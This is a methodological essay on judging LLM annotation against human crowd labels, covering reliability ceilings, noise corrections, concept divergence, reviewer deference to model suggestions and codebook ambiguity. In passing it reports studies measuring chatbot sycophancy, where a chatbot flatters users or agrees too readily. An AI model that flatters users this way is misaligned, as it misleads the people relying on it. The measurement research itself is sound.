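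The alt-test requires the same people to label every text, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and checks how much alpha changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56, with enough statistical confidence. Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of the pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompt. They recommend the test only where the human labels have an alpha of at least 0.2, because random labels could pass in their simulations when that alpha was below 0.1.

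Both tests compare a model with whatever concept most of the annotators share. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool with a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct labels. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. In real data on chatbot safety, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. Omar and colleagues also note that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the humans. Passing therefore supports replacing one annotator with the model, but it doesn't show that the crowd's labels measure what the study defined.

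### The ceiling set by human noise

Human error also limits how closely any model can match human labels. The effect is easiest to calculate for numerical scores. Suppose several workers rate each message for toxicity from 1 to 7, and the study averages their ratings. The reliability of this average is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between messages, with the rest due to random differences between workers. It rises with the number of workers k:

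reliability = σ²_τ / (σ²_τ + σ²_ε / k),

where σ²_τ is the variance between messages and σ²_ε the variance of the workers' random errors. If three workers give a reliability of 0.64, ten similar workers would give about 0.86.

A model that perfectly predicted the underlying scores would still have a correlation of only √0.64 = 0.80 with the three-worker average. To estimate what the correlation would be without random error, researchers divide by the square root of both reliabilities:

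r_true = r_observed / √(rel_x × rel_y).

Suppose the observed correlation between the model and the crowd is 0.56. If the crowd's reliability is 0.64 and the study treats the model's reliability as 1.0, the corrected correlation is 0.56 / √(0.64 × 1.0) = 0.70.

Noise in the crowd's ratings explains part of the distance between 0.56 and 1, but a gap of 0.30 remains. The model may be using a different concept from the crowd, applying the same concept badly, or lacking context that the workers had. The size of the gap doesn't show which. The estimate of the crowd's reliability could also be wrong, especially if it comes from a small sample.

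The correction removes only random error, so if most workers wrongly treat swearing as toxic, the formula counts their mistake as part of the true score. It also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the crowd's. If the model makes the same mistake about swearing, the observed correlation already overstates how well the model measures toxicity, and the correction raises it further.

Correcting for noise can leave most of the gap between model and human ratings in place. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe streets look with human ratings. The observed correlation was 0.262, and the estimated ceiling was 0.737. The correction raised the correlation only to 0.355.

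Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use both the ceiling and a held-out comparison. People rated how likely someone would be to use phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. The held-out comparison is the average correlation between a single rater and the mean of the others, which represents a typical person. The ceiling is the square root of reliability, which represents a perfect model. A model can beat a typical person and still fall well short of the ceiling. The ratings were least reliable for non-binary people, which lowered the ceiling, so the same correlation would be a better result for them than for women.

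Categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic" need a different formula. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, assumes that annotators err independently and are equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels. With three labels, pairs of humans agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each person chose the correct label about 83.9% of the time. The model agreed with individual humans 60.3% of the time, and correcting for human error raised this to 68.9%. The assumption of independent errors would fail if some annotators shared a different definition of a label.

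### Why repeated runs are a poor measure of reliability

The example above gave the model a reliability of 1.0. Researchers often justify such a figure by showing that repeated runs of the same prompt produce nearly identical labels. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), for instance, presents agreement among five runs of an LLM as evidence that the labels are reliable.

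Five runs of one model differ from five workers because each run starts from the same trained model and the same prompt, whereas workers bring different backgrounds and make partly independent mistakes. Repeated runs show only the randomness in how the model generates its answer, which researchers can reduce to almost nothing by changing a setting.

An LLM's scores can be almost identical from run to run and still correlate weakly with people's own answers on the same subjects. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had an LLM score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation for concern about AI safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. The reliability of the scores across five runs was above 0.99. The organisations and people who wrote the submissions had also answered survey questions on these subjects, but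 the correlations between the LLM's scores and their answers were only 0.03, 0.18 and 0.10. This doesn't prove that the model misread the texts, because people may write one thing to a regulator and report another in a survey. The model's instructions also focused on how prominent a concern was in the text, while the survey asked how strongly people felt it.

Changing the prompt is a harder test. According to *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), labels can shift considerably between prompts that mean the same thing, particularly when the task requires interpretation. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends measuring reliability separately for repeated runs, prompts and models. Agreement across models needs the most careful interpretation, since a low figure may mean that the models use different concepts.

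The choice affects the correction. If the model's reliability across equivalent prompts were 0.81 instead of 1.0, the corrected correlation in the earlier example would be 0.56 / √(0.64 × 0.81), or about 0.78, instead of 0.70. Part of the apparent difference between the model and the crowd would then come from the wording of one prompt. If a study used only that prompt, its labels still contain the effects of that wording, so 0.70 is the correlation that describes them. The higher figure estimates what the model might achieve if the researchers averaged its scores over many equivalent prompts.

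## When low agreement points to a different concept

Even after a correction for noise, a model and a crowd may disagree because they apply the same label to different things. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) suggest this may have happened with one label in a large experiment, and they published enough detail for readers to check how well the evidence supports this.

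### A label with an F1 of 0.20

The experiment used quotes from recorded group conversations. New Yorkers talked in 2022 about what had helped them during the COVID-19 pandemic and how they had decided whether to get vaccinated. Bostonians talked in 2021 about problems in their communities. The researchers drew 200 quotes from each city's conversations. Local partners helped write a codebook for each city, with 20 labels for New York and 41 for Boston. A quote could receive several labels or none.

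410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each quote in each version of the experiment, and a label counted as the crowd's label if at least three of them chose it. One group per city worked without help as the human baseline, while other groups saw labels that a model had suggested. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B labelled the New York quotes using the same style of prompt.

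F1 against the unassisted crowd averaged 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama across the 20 New York labels. The two models scored 0.62 against each other. GPT-4's scores for individual labels ranged from 0.81, for talk of life after the pandemic, to 0.13, for reflections on the conversation itself. It scored 0.20 on "Health Education & Support", which the codebook defines as a speaker mentioning that community health educators influenced a health decision. The codebook's example is a health worker who came to a school to explain the research on masks.

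Schroeder and colleagues reason that if people agree strongly with each other and a model systematically labels the same thing differently, the model may have a different background concept. They give "Health Education & Support" as a possible example.

### Five premises

The step from low agreement to concept divergence depends on five premises:

1. The people in the crowd mostly agree with one another.
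2. The model labels consistently.
3. The crowd and the model had the same instructions.
4. Their disagreements follow a pattern.
5. A different concept explains the pattern better than mistakes in applying a shared concept.

Each premise rules out a simpler explanation, such as noisy workers, a noisy model or a difference the researchers introduced. If all five hold, concept divergence is the most likely explanation, but it is still not proven.

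### Agreement within the crowd

If the workers disagree among themselves, there is no single crowd concept to compare with the model's. Schroeder and colleagues checked agreement before the main experiment by having 15 workers label the same 19 New York quotes. Krippendorff's alpha was low to medium, depending on the label. They don't report a figure for each label, so it is unclear how well people agreed on "Health Education & Support".

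The main experiment also suggests that the workers were often split. A majority of the unassisted workers confirmed 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned, but only 8% were confirmed by all five.

The label was also rare. The crowd applied it to 13 quotes, and GPT-4 used it about twice as often. An F1 of 0.20 implies that they agreed on only about four quotes, when chance would produce about two. GPT-4 therefore labeled about 31% of the crowd's 13 quotes, but with so few quotes the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13% to 58%. Two more shared quotes would have raised F1 to about 0.3.

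It is also not unusual for agreement to be far lower on one label than on the others. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges and people rated the same 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference.

One way to test the first premise is to sort the texts by how far people agree on them. If a model still disagrees with people on the texts where people agree, disagreement among people can't be the reason. Sorting by agreement is what He and colleagues did with ratings of commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. On one of the two criteria, all six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. On nearly half the messages, scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

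Researchers who use people's labels to select clear texts should compare the model with different people, as they should for contested texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* uses two people's labels to decide whether a text is clear and compares the model with a third person. Models agreed with the third person much less on texts the other two had labeled differently, so ambiguity is a serious rival explanation for low agreement.

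Still, the argument may not need a premise as strong as the first one. Workers can split on individual texts and still lean one way on a whole class of texts. If five workers vote on each of 60 messages that insult someone's skill, the 300 votes can show that workers rarely treat such insults as toxic, even if few messages get a unanimous vote.

### Consistency of the model

Schroeder and colleagues prompted each model once per quote, so their results can't show whether GPT-4 would have given the same labels on another run or with a reworded prompt. The comparison with Llama provides some indirect evidence. For "Health Education & Support", the precision and recall between the two models imply an F1 of about 0.58, while Llama scored 0.32 against the crowd. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to agree this much if GPT-4 were choosing labels at random.

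The models could be this similar without sharing a concept of health education. Their prompts had the same style, and both models may react to the same surface wording. Both also used the label more often than the crowd did, which makes a higher F1 between them more likely.

A model can also be consistent because it overlooks relevant content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven LLM judges with edits that changed a text's wording but not the quality being judged, and with edits that slightly changed that quality. Judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after the first kind of edit, but only 0.319 for changing it after the second. The second premise therefore needs evidence that labels stay the same when only the wording changes and that they change when the relevant content does.

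Different models can also disagree with people on different labels. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a small study of relationship advice from chatbots, compared scores from LLM judges and people on several forms of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Gemini 3 Flash usually found more cases than people did where a chatbot accepted the user's framing of a problem. Claude 3 Haiku was closer to people on framing but found excessive reassurance and vague advice far more often than they did.

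### The same instructions

In the New York experiment, the workers and the models used the same codebook but received different instructions. The prompt told the models to return a "comprehensive" set of labels, including every one that applied. The workers had to spend at least three minutes on the codebook, then answered seven questions about each quote by ticking boxes, with definitions available in pop-ups.

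The on-screen question for the labels "Health Education & Support" and "Reducing barriers" asked about positive roles that community organisations had played in health decisions. But the codebook defines "Reducing barriers" as any mention of a barrier to someone's health decisions, and its example is a speaker who felt that a doctor didn't listen. A worker guided by the question would probably not apply the label to that quote, but a model guided by the definition would. GPT-4 used "Reducing barriers" at least three times as often as the crowd. The mismatch in wording may not be the cause, but it could produce such a gap even if people and the model understood barriers in the same way. In that case, the model would be following the codebook and the crowd would not.

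*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more obvious mismatch. Several models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them. One speaker had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. People rated the interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly said they were astonished. Where the ratings differed most, people had often rewarded a good inference, while the judge had rewarded a close match to the speaker's words.

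The judge was instructed to penalise unsupported information, while the human rubric gave credit for capturing the speaker's intended meaning, including what was only implied. Those instructions would produce much of the disagreement even if the judge's concept of a faithful interpretation were no narrower than the human raters'.

Identical wording doesn't fully solve the problem, since people may also learn from training, practice questions or page layout. Researchers can at least record anything that only the people or only the model received.

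### A pattern in the disagreements

Random mistakes should be scattered across many kinds of text, while disagreements caused by a different concept should have something in common. In the invented example from the discussion of kappa, the crowd marked 40 of the 200 chat messages as toxic and the model marked 60, including 20 that the crowd also marked. To check for a different concept, a researcher could read the 40 messages that only the model marked and look for a shared feature.

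A researcher who reads the 40 messages that only the model marked might notice that many mock another player's skill, like "you are awful at this". Someone who hasn't seen either set of labels then records which of the 200 messages contain such an insult. The insults appear in 34 of those 40 messages (85%) and in 30 of the other 160 (19%). If they were unrelated to the disagreement, only about 13 of the 40 would contain one.

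These figures locate the disagreement. To see whose labels vary with the feature, the researcher has to compare messages that have it with messages that don't. Suppose the other 30 insults about skill consist of 8 messages that both sides marked, 4 that only the crowd marked and 18 that neither marked. The full comparison would then look like this:

| | With an insult about skill | Without one |
|---|---|---|
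| Messages | 64 | 136 |
| Both mark | 8 | 12 |
| Only the model marks | 34 | 6 |
| Only the crowd marks | 4 | 16 |
| Neither marks | 18 | 102 |
| Share the model marks | 66% | 13% |
| Share the crowd marks | 19% | 21% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The model is five times as likely to mark a message if it contains an insult about skill, whereas the crowd marks messages with and without such insults at nearly the same rate. The overall kappa of 0.21 combines moderate agreement on most messages with almost no agreement on those that contain these insults.

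The crowd marked 20 messages that the model missed. If the model had simply added insults about skill to the crowd's concept, it would have marked these too, so they must have another explanation, perhaps slang that the model didn't recognise. A broader concept also can't fully explain the results for "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4 used the label more often than the crowd but missed about nine of the crowd's 13 quotes. Schroeder and colleagues recommend analysing errors on ambiguous labels but don't report such an analysis for this label.

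The main objection to a pattern check is that anyone who reads 40 messages closely enough will find something they share. The researcher can guard against this by looking for a shared feature in half of the disagreements and then counting it in the other half, or in new messages. The feature may also occur alongside another one that the model is reacting to. If most insults about skill also contain swearing, the model may be reacting to the swearing, and the researcher would need to test it on insults about skill that contain no swearing.

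Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) automate the search in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They had GPT-4o list words and phrases relevant to safety in a public dataset of chatbot conversations, then reduced the list to 483 features, such as ammunition. Another model recorded which features each text contained, about ten on average. A simple statistical model then used these features and one annotator's labels to learn a rule for that annotator. The rule treats a text as safe unless some feature counts against it, so researchers can read the rule as a list of what the annotator considers unsafe.

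The features describe what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful. Differences between two annotators' rules should therefore reflect how they judge the same content. The rules predicted the labels of LLM annotators with more than 80% accuracy and also predicted how annotators would respond to edited texts. But the method can find only patterns that its features can express, and a list of things mentioned would probably miss the difference between an insult and teasing between friends.

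### Systematic mistakes

Even a clear pattern does not establish the last premise, because labels alone cannot distinguish a systematic mistake from the correct use of another concept. Suppose the crowd regards insults about skill as ordinary trash talk. One model might have a wider concept of toxicity that includes them, while another might share the crowd's concept but misread these insults as attacks on character, which the crowd counts as toxic. Both models could mark the same 60 messages.

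Let f(x) be the model's label for text x and c(x) the label that the crowd's concept requires. The model may be correctly applying a concept that covers everything f marks, or it may be applying the crowd's concept and making a mistake wherever f(x) ≠ c(x). Both descriptions fit every possible set of labels, so collecting more texts would make the pattern clearer but would not show which description is correct.

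The pattern of disagreement can help distinguish a different concept from a mistake. If a model disagreed with people mainly on messages near the end of a long prompt, hardly anyone would call that a concept of toxicity. A rule against insulting people's skill is more plausible as a concept. But mistakes can resemble a reasonable concept. Oesterling and colleagues describe safety tasks in which annotators should judge only a chatbot's reply but may judge the whole exchange, including the user's request. An annotator who did this could mark a polite refusal as unsafe because the user had asked about weapons. The labels would look like the result of a strict view of safety, but the annotator would have misunderstood the task.

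The best reply to this objection is to change the instructions. In the chat example, the researcher adds a sentence to the prompt stating that insults about skill don't count as toxic, and runs the same messages again. In a separate prompt that doesn't mention toxicity, the model has to say whether each message insults someone's skill. There are three main outcomes:

- The model stops marking the insults but keeps its other labels. It can apply the crowd's rule when the prompt states it, so the original definition was probably the source of the disagreement.
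- The model recognises the insults in the separate task but still marks them as toxic. It is then following something other than the new definition.
- The model can't reliably recognise the insults. Its labels then say little about its concept, because it would misapply the rule under any definition.

The labels on the other messages are an important control, because a longer prompt might make the model mark fewer messages of every kind. The researcher can also run the test in reverse by telling a new group of workers that insults about skill do count. If these workers mark the messages that the model originally marked, the model and the original workers differed more in their definitions than in their ability to read the texts.

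The first outcome leaves some doubt, because a model that shared the crowd's concept but misread the insults might correct itself once the prompt drew attention to them. Stronger interventions, such as swapping the names of two labels while keeping their definitions, help to distinguish a misreading from a different concept. Schroeder and colleagues did not vary the instructions for "Health Education & Support". The score of 0.20 is a good reason to examine the disputed quotes, but it is weak evidence of a different concept because there were so few quotes, the level of crowd agreement is unknown, and the two sets of instructions differed.

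### When people review the model's labels

Many projects have people check a model's labels instead of labelling independently, which can remove the low agreement that would point to a different concept. Schroeder and colleagues tried three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions to workers. One group saw them as a line of text below the quote. Another saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. A third group saw the suggested boxes already highlighted.

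The workers accepted most of the suggestions. Without suggestions, a majority of workers had confirmed only 40% of GPT-4's labels, but with them the figure was between 81% and 87%. When the researchers used labels from people who had seen the text suggestions as the standard, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in a similar test with its own suggestions. GPT-4's largest gain was on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76, although the model's labels had not changed. A researcher who had only the assisted labels would have no reason to suspect a problem with this label.

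Agreement among the workers also rose. All five confirmed 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and 38% when the boxes were already highlighted. Reviewing can therefore make workers appear to agree more with each other and with the model.

It can also change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, the crowd found only four quotes in which a speaker based a vaccination decision on data. After workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the number was 19, the same as for the wish to get back to normal. An analyst using the first set of labels would conclude that data rarely influenced these speakers, while the second set would make data look like a fairly common motive.

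The workers may have deferred to the model, or the suggestions may have reminded them of labels they had overlooked among the 20 on offer. There are some signs that they kept paying attention. They spent longer on each quote than the unassisted group, although they also had an extra question to answer, and they did not fail significantly more comprehension checks. Without an independent expert standard, we can't tell from the experiment whether the assisted labels were better or worse. Either way, we can't use the assisted labels to test whether people and GPT-4 started with the same concept, so projects that rely on review need people to label some texts before seeing any suggestions.

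### Judging harmful stereotypes

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful stereotypes, satisfies more of the premises. The researchers had 23 LLMs write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages and found 1,580 associations between characteristics that appeared together unusually often, such as manual work and illiteracy. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated on a five-point scale whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, with about eight people rating each one. The 23 models each rated the same associations three times.

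People and models received the same questions and the same definition, under which a stereotype is harmful if many people hold it and it could lead to prejudice against the group or worse treatment of its members. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62, and the models' ratings were only 0.11 points lower overall.

Models rated stereotypes involving education, income, religion, immigration status and several other characteristics as less harmful than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points. They rated stereotypes involving gender as more harmful, by 0.12 points. After the researchers adjusted for some models giving higher harm ratings overall, nearly every model family showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

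Agreement among people is the weaker part of the evidence. The standard deviation of the ratings for a single association averaged 1.00 among people and 0.61 among models. With so few people rating each association, some results will be odd. For instance, the panel gave the link between living in a city and having no children an average harm rating of 4.29 out of 5. The differences between subjects are based on averages over many associations, which reduces this noise but not the effect of any view that most of the panel shares. Everyone on the panel lived in the United Kingdom and about 90% were white, and Le Jeune and colleagues expect that a different panel would change the list of subjects on which people and models disagree.

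The study can't settle the last premise because the researchers did not vary the rating instructions. The models may have a concept of harm that gives more weight to gender, which has long been a focus of research on fairness in AI. Or they may share the panel's concept but have different beliefs about which stereotypes are widespread or lead to unfair treatment. The definition depends on those facts, so either explanation could produce the same ratings. The instructions also told raters to answer according to what they personally considered harmful, and it is unclear what that means for a model. It would be useful to state in the instructions that stereotypes about income and education count as much as those about gender, and see whether the pattern disappears.

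The cause matters less to a developer using one of these models to screen stories. Education, employment and income were among the most common subjects of the harmful associations in the stories, and the models underrated harm in these areas. A model used this way would therefore be too lenient on some of the stereotypes that LLMs produce most often.

Research on sycophancy shows why it helps to check a label's definition before interpreting low agreement between a model and people. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways in which researchers measure sycophancy and found that current research does not evaluate how people perceive it. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, studied those perceptions and found three related parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.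 People also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. A model judge given only the word "sycophantic", without a definition, might therefore apply it to warmth that people would accept.

In *FIGS* (2026), the judge scores sycophancy separately from whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings appropriately, using a detailed prompt for each. Agreement on sycophancy was measured with weighted kappa, which treats near misses as less serious. It was 0.75 between the judge and people on the validation set and 0.60 among the people themselves. On new data, agreement between the judge and people was 0.63. The judge and people can therefore agree closely on sycophancy, but finding out how much of that agreement comes from the definitions would require a comparison with a less detailed prompt.

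## Ruling out ambiguous texts, unclear rules and careless labelling

A model and a crowd may disagree about which messages are toxic even if they share the same concept of toxicity. A worker may have been tired, or the codebook may not cover the case. Such causes call for different remedies, and most leave a recognisable pattern in the labels.

### Five sources of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of problems:

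- *Error*: the annotator didn't follow the instructions.
- *Ambiguity*: the instructions don't contain enough information to determine the label.
- *Impossibility*: the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the label.
- *Subjectivity*: the label depends on the annotator's own values, beliefs or feelings.
- *Annotator identity*: the wrong kind of annotator did the work. A model's choice between two chatbot replies, for example, can't stand in for a human preference.

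All five problems could affect the label for "you are awful at this". A tired worker might mark it as harmless even though the codebook lists insults about skill (error), or the codebook might not mention skill (ambiguity). If the message was teasing between friends, a worker who sees only that one line can't tell (impossibility). The project may have asked whether the message is hurtful, which people judge differently (subjectivity). Or the company may have wanted its players' views but hired people who had never played the game (identity).

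Concept divergence is distinct from ambiguity, but ambiguous instructions make it possible because people and models can fill the same gap differently. Unclear instructions alone should leave some people and some models on each side of a disagreement, whereas concept divergence should put most people on one side and the model on the other.

Project managers often assume that annotators disagree because they make mistakes. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers rejected the work of large numbers of annotators, and refused to pay them, because agreement was low. If the instructions caused the disagreement, this is unfair to the workers, and their replacements will probably disagree just as much.

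A simple test for error is to have the same people relabel some of the texts after a delay. Someone who clicked the wrong box will often correct it, while someone with a firm view of toxicity will usually repeat the label. Researchers call this consistency test–retest reliability, and they rarely measure it. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported it. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long the delay should be, and people's understanding of a concept can change as they label.

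### Comparing the model's mistakes with people's

Researchers can also give some texts to annotators who did not help create the reference labels. If these people make the same mistakes as the model, the task itself is probably difficult or unclear. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* on four education tasks, such as rating the grammar of language learners' sentences on a four-level scale. Two graduate students labelled 40 texts per task, using the same instructions as the model.

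Xu and colleagues first separated mistakes of one level from larger ones. Then, for each type, they divided the model's errors into a part due to the task and a part due to the model. If people make such errors at rate h and the model at rate m, the part due to the task is

m × h / (h + m),

and the rest is due to the model. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all of the improvement was in the part due to the model, while the part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point.

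The formula itself produces much of the apparent evidence that better models can't overcome the ambiguity in a task. Suppose people mislabel 10% of texts, and a new model reduces the error rate from 40% to 30%. The part of the error that the formula attributes to the task falls only from 8% to 7.5%, whatever the reason for the improvement. The formula also ignores which texts are mislabelled. If the students and the model each mislabel 20% of the texts, the result is the same whether they mislabel the same texts or entirely different ones. Comparing the mistakes text by text is more informative.

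### Fourteen political science tasks

The main evidence that ambiguity explains disagreement comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Its three authors took one yes-or-no concept, such as taxes, climate security or negative campaigning, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. They had 13 LLMs label the texts, ranging from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The authors, all PhD students trained in political science, independently labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. They didn't discuss difficult cases because the models couldn't.

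The table groups the tasks by how well the three coders agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The split among models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and about 0.25 when two of the 13 give the other answer.

| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the coders, excluding Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
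| Split among models when the coders were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Split among models when the coders disagreed | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Models' agreement with one coder when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with one coder when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on the texts that divided the coders, as would be expected if those texts were ambiguous.

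Some of the disputed texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* show where the codebook was unclear. The hardest concept was emotive rhetoric in Parliament, on which the coders' alpha was −0.02. In one speech, the speaker praised a colleague's "distinguished record", and the codebook didn't specify whether such routine courtesies count as emotive. In the climate task, a speaker described a threat to the survival of the Maldives. The codebook listed existential harm as a borderline case but gave no clear rule for it. Other texts may be nearly impossible to label. One Cold War note consists of a few fragments, including "Rebels are not all of the same stripe", and the coders had to decide whether its main subject was political or military.

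Ambiguous texts are hard to find without having someone label them. The researchers tested six features, including rare words, negation and hedging. Only length was clearly associated with disagreement among the coders, and none of the six was clearly associated with disagreement among the models. The researchers suspect that ambiguity depends on how a particular passage relates to a particular rule.

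### What a clearer codebook changed

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes a more detailed codebook for one task, which was to decide whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters. The new codebook added clearer definitions, examples and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

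The coders' improvement may be inflated because they had already labelled these texts and one of them probably wrote the new rules. A test with crowd workers avoids this problem. The researchers randomly assigned 10 workers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, and all of them labelled the same 20 texts. The workers' alpha was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. Their agreement with the coders also rose, from 60% to 66%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

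Some of the original disagreement therefore came from the codebook. But the experiment can't rule out concept divergence, because a clearer definition would also increase agreement if people and models had originally relied on different concepts where the codebook was unclear. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to check whether the disagreements that disappeared were mostly within each group or between people and models.

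The researchers also rewrote the climate codebook to make its rules clearer, but they still found 24 ambiguous passages among the 200 they reviewed afterwards. The estimated relationship between a type of country and its climate rhetoric could change sign depending on how they labelled such passages.

### Crowd workers and easy texts

Each of 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts for one task. Half of the texts were those the models had agreed on most, and half were those they had agreed on least. The workers also disagreed more on the texts where the models had disagreed. On these samples, the average alpha with the coders was 0.33 for models and 0.20 for workers.

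For two of the tasks, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also includes labels from political scientists who specialise in the subject. On the easier texts, two experts agreed 93% of the time, as did two coders, but two crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time. On the harder texts, agreement was 60% among both experts and coders, and 66% among crowd workers. Ambiguity should mainly reduce agreement on hard texts, so the crowd workers' low agreement on easy ones suggests that they were inattentive or had trouble understanding the codebook.

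The workers may also have used a different concept. In the climate security task, their alpha with the coders was 0.02, compared with 0.36 for the models. To someone who hasn't studied international relations, "climate security" could easily suggest protection from floods and storms, but the codebook defined it as presenting climate change as a threat to international security. Having the workers label the same texts again would help distinguish a different concept from carelessness, because workers with a different concept should repeat their earlier answers more often than careless workers.

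### Did the models agree with each other against people?

Similar agreement scores could still hide a divide in which models agree with models and people with people. The averages in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* make it possible to estimate how often each kind of pair chose the same label:

| Pair | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders | 87% | 75% |
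| Two models | about 88% | about 85% |
| A model and a coder | about 86% | about 77% |

On the less reliable tasks, two models agreed more often than a model and a coder did. This could happen if everyone shared one concept but the models made fewer random mistakes than the coders. Agreement between a model and a coder would then be roughly midway between the figures for two models and for two coders, at about 88% on the more reliable tasks and 80% on the others. The estimates are only two or three points lower, which may reflect rounding and averaging, so there is little sign of a general divide between models and people.

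An average over seven tasks could still hide a divide on one of them, and the paper doesn't report agreement among the models for each task. The closest evidence comes from the 20-text samples. For the claim that Western democracies are dysfunctional, a theme in Chinese state media, alpha with the coders was 0.22 for models and 0.43 for crowd workers. Models also agreed slightly less with the coders than workers did on European financial legislation. On gun regulation, both groups had an alpha of about −0.15 with the coders, which is worse than chance. These tasks deserve a closer look, but the samples are tiny, and half the texts were chosen because the models disagreed on them, so the models can't have been united on that half.

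### How much the result can support

One objection is that the authors did the coding themselves and knew what they hoped to find. They compared their labels with the original annotators' in three of the studies and found no more disagreement than among themselves. The experts' labels also followed the same general pattern as the authors' labels.

Most of the original studies hadn't published their codebooks, so *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* used new ones that GPT-5.5 drafted from the articles and the researchers then checked and corrected. Models may find it easier to follow rules that a model wrote, so the paper repeats the analysis on three further studies with codebooks written by experts. In one of them, annotators sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about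 0.44 with the original annotators, who had an alpha of 0.45 with each other. Model-drafted codebooks are therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

The shared codebook is a more serious limit. The study shows that recent models can apply written rules about as consistently as people can. It doesn't show that they would understand "climate security" as people do if the prompt contained only those words, and many published studies use prompts like that. Several of the concepts, such as taxes and fiscal policy, are also less contested than toxicity or hate.

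The study is still strong evidence against assuming by default that low agreement is a sign of different concepts, especially when nobody knows how well people agree with each other, as with Schroeder and colleagues' health education label.

### Several concepts within one crowd

Even when people disagree, their labels may not be noise. Suppose three workers label 200 chat messages. The messages include 20 of each kind in the table, and all three workers consider the other 140 harmless.

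| Kind of message | Ana | Ben | Carla | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at one's own mistake | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Insult about skill | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| Sarcastic praise | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |

All three kinds of message get the crowd label "toxic", although no worker considers all three toxic. A model that applied Ana's concept perfectly would miss a third of the messages with that label. A model that marked all 60 as toxic would match the crowd label every time, but each worker would reject 20 of its labels. So how closely a model matches the crowd label doesn't show whether it shares any worker's concept. Correcting for unreliability doesn't help, because the correction treats the differences between Ana, Ben and Carla as random.

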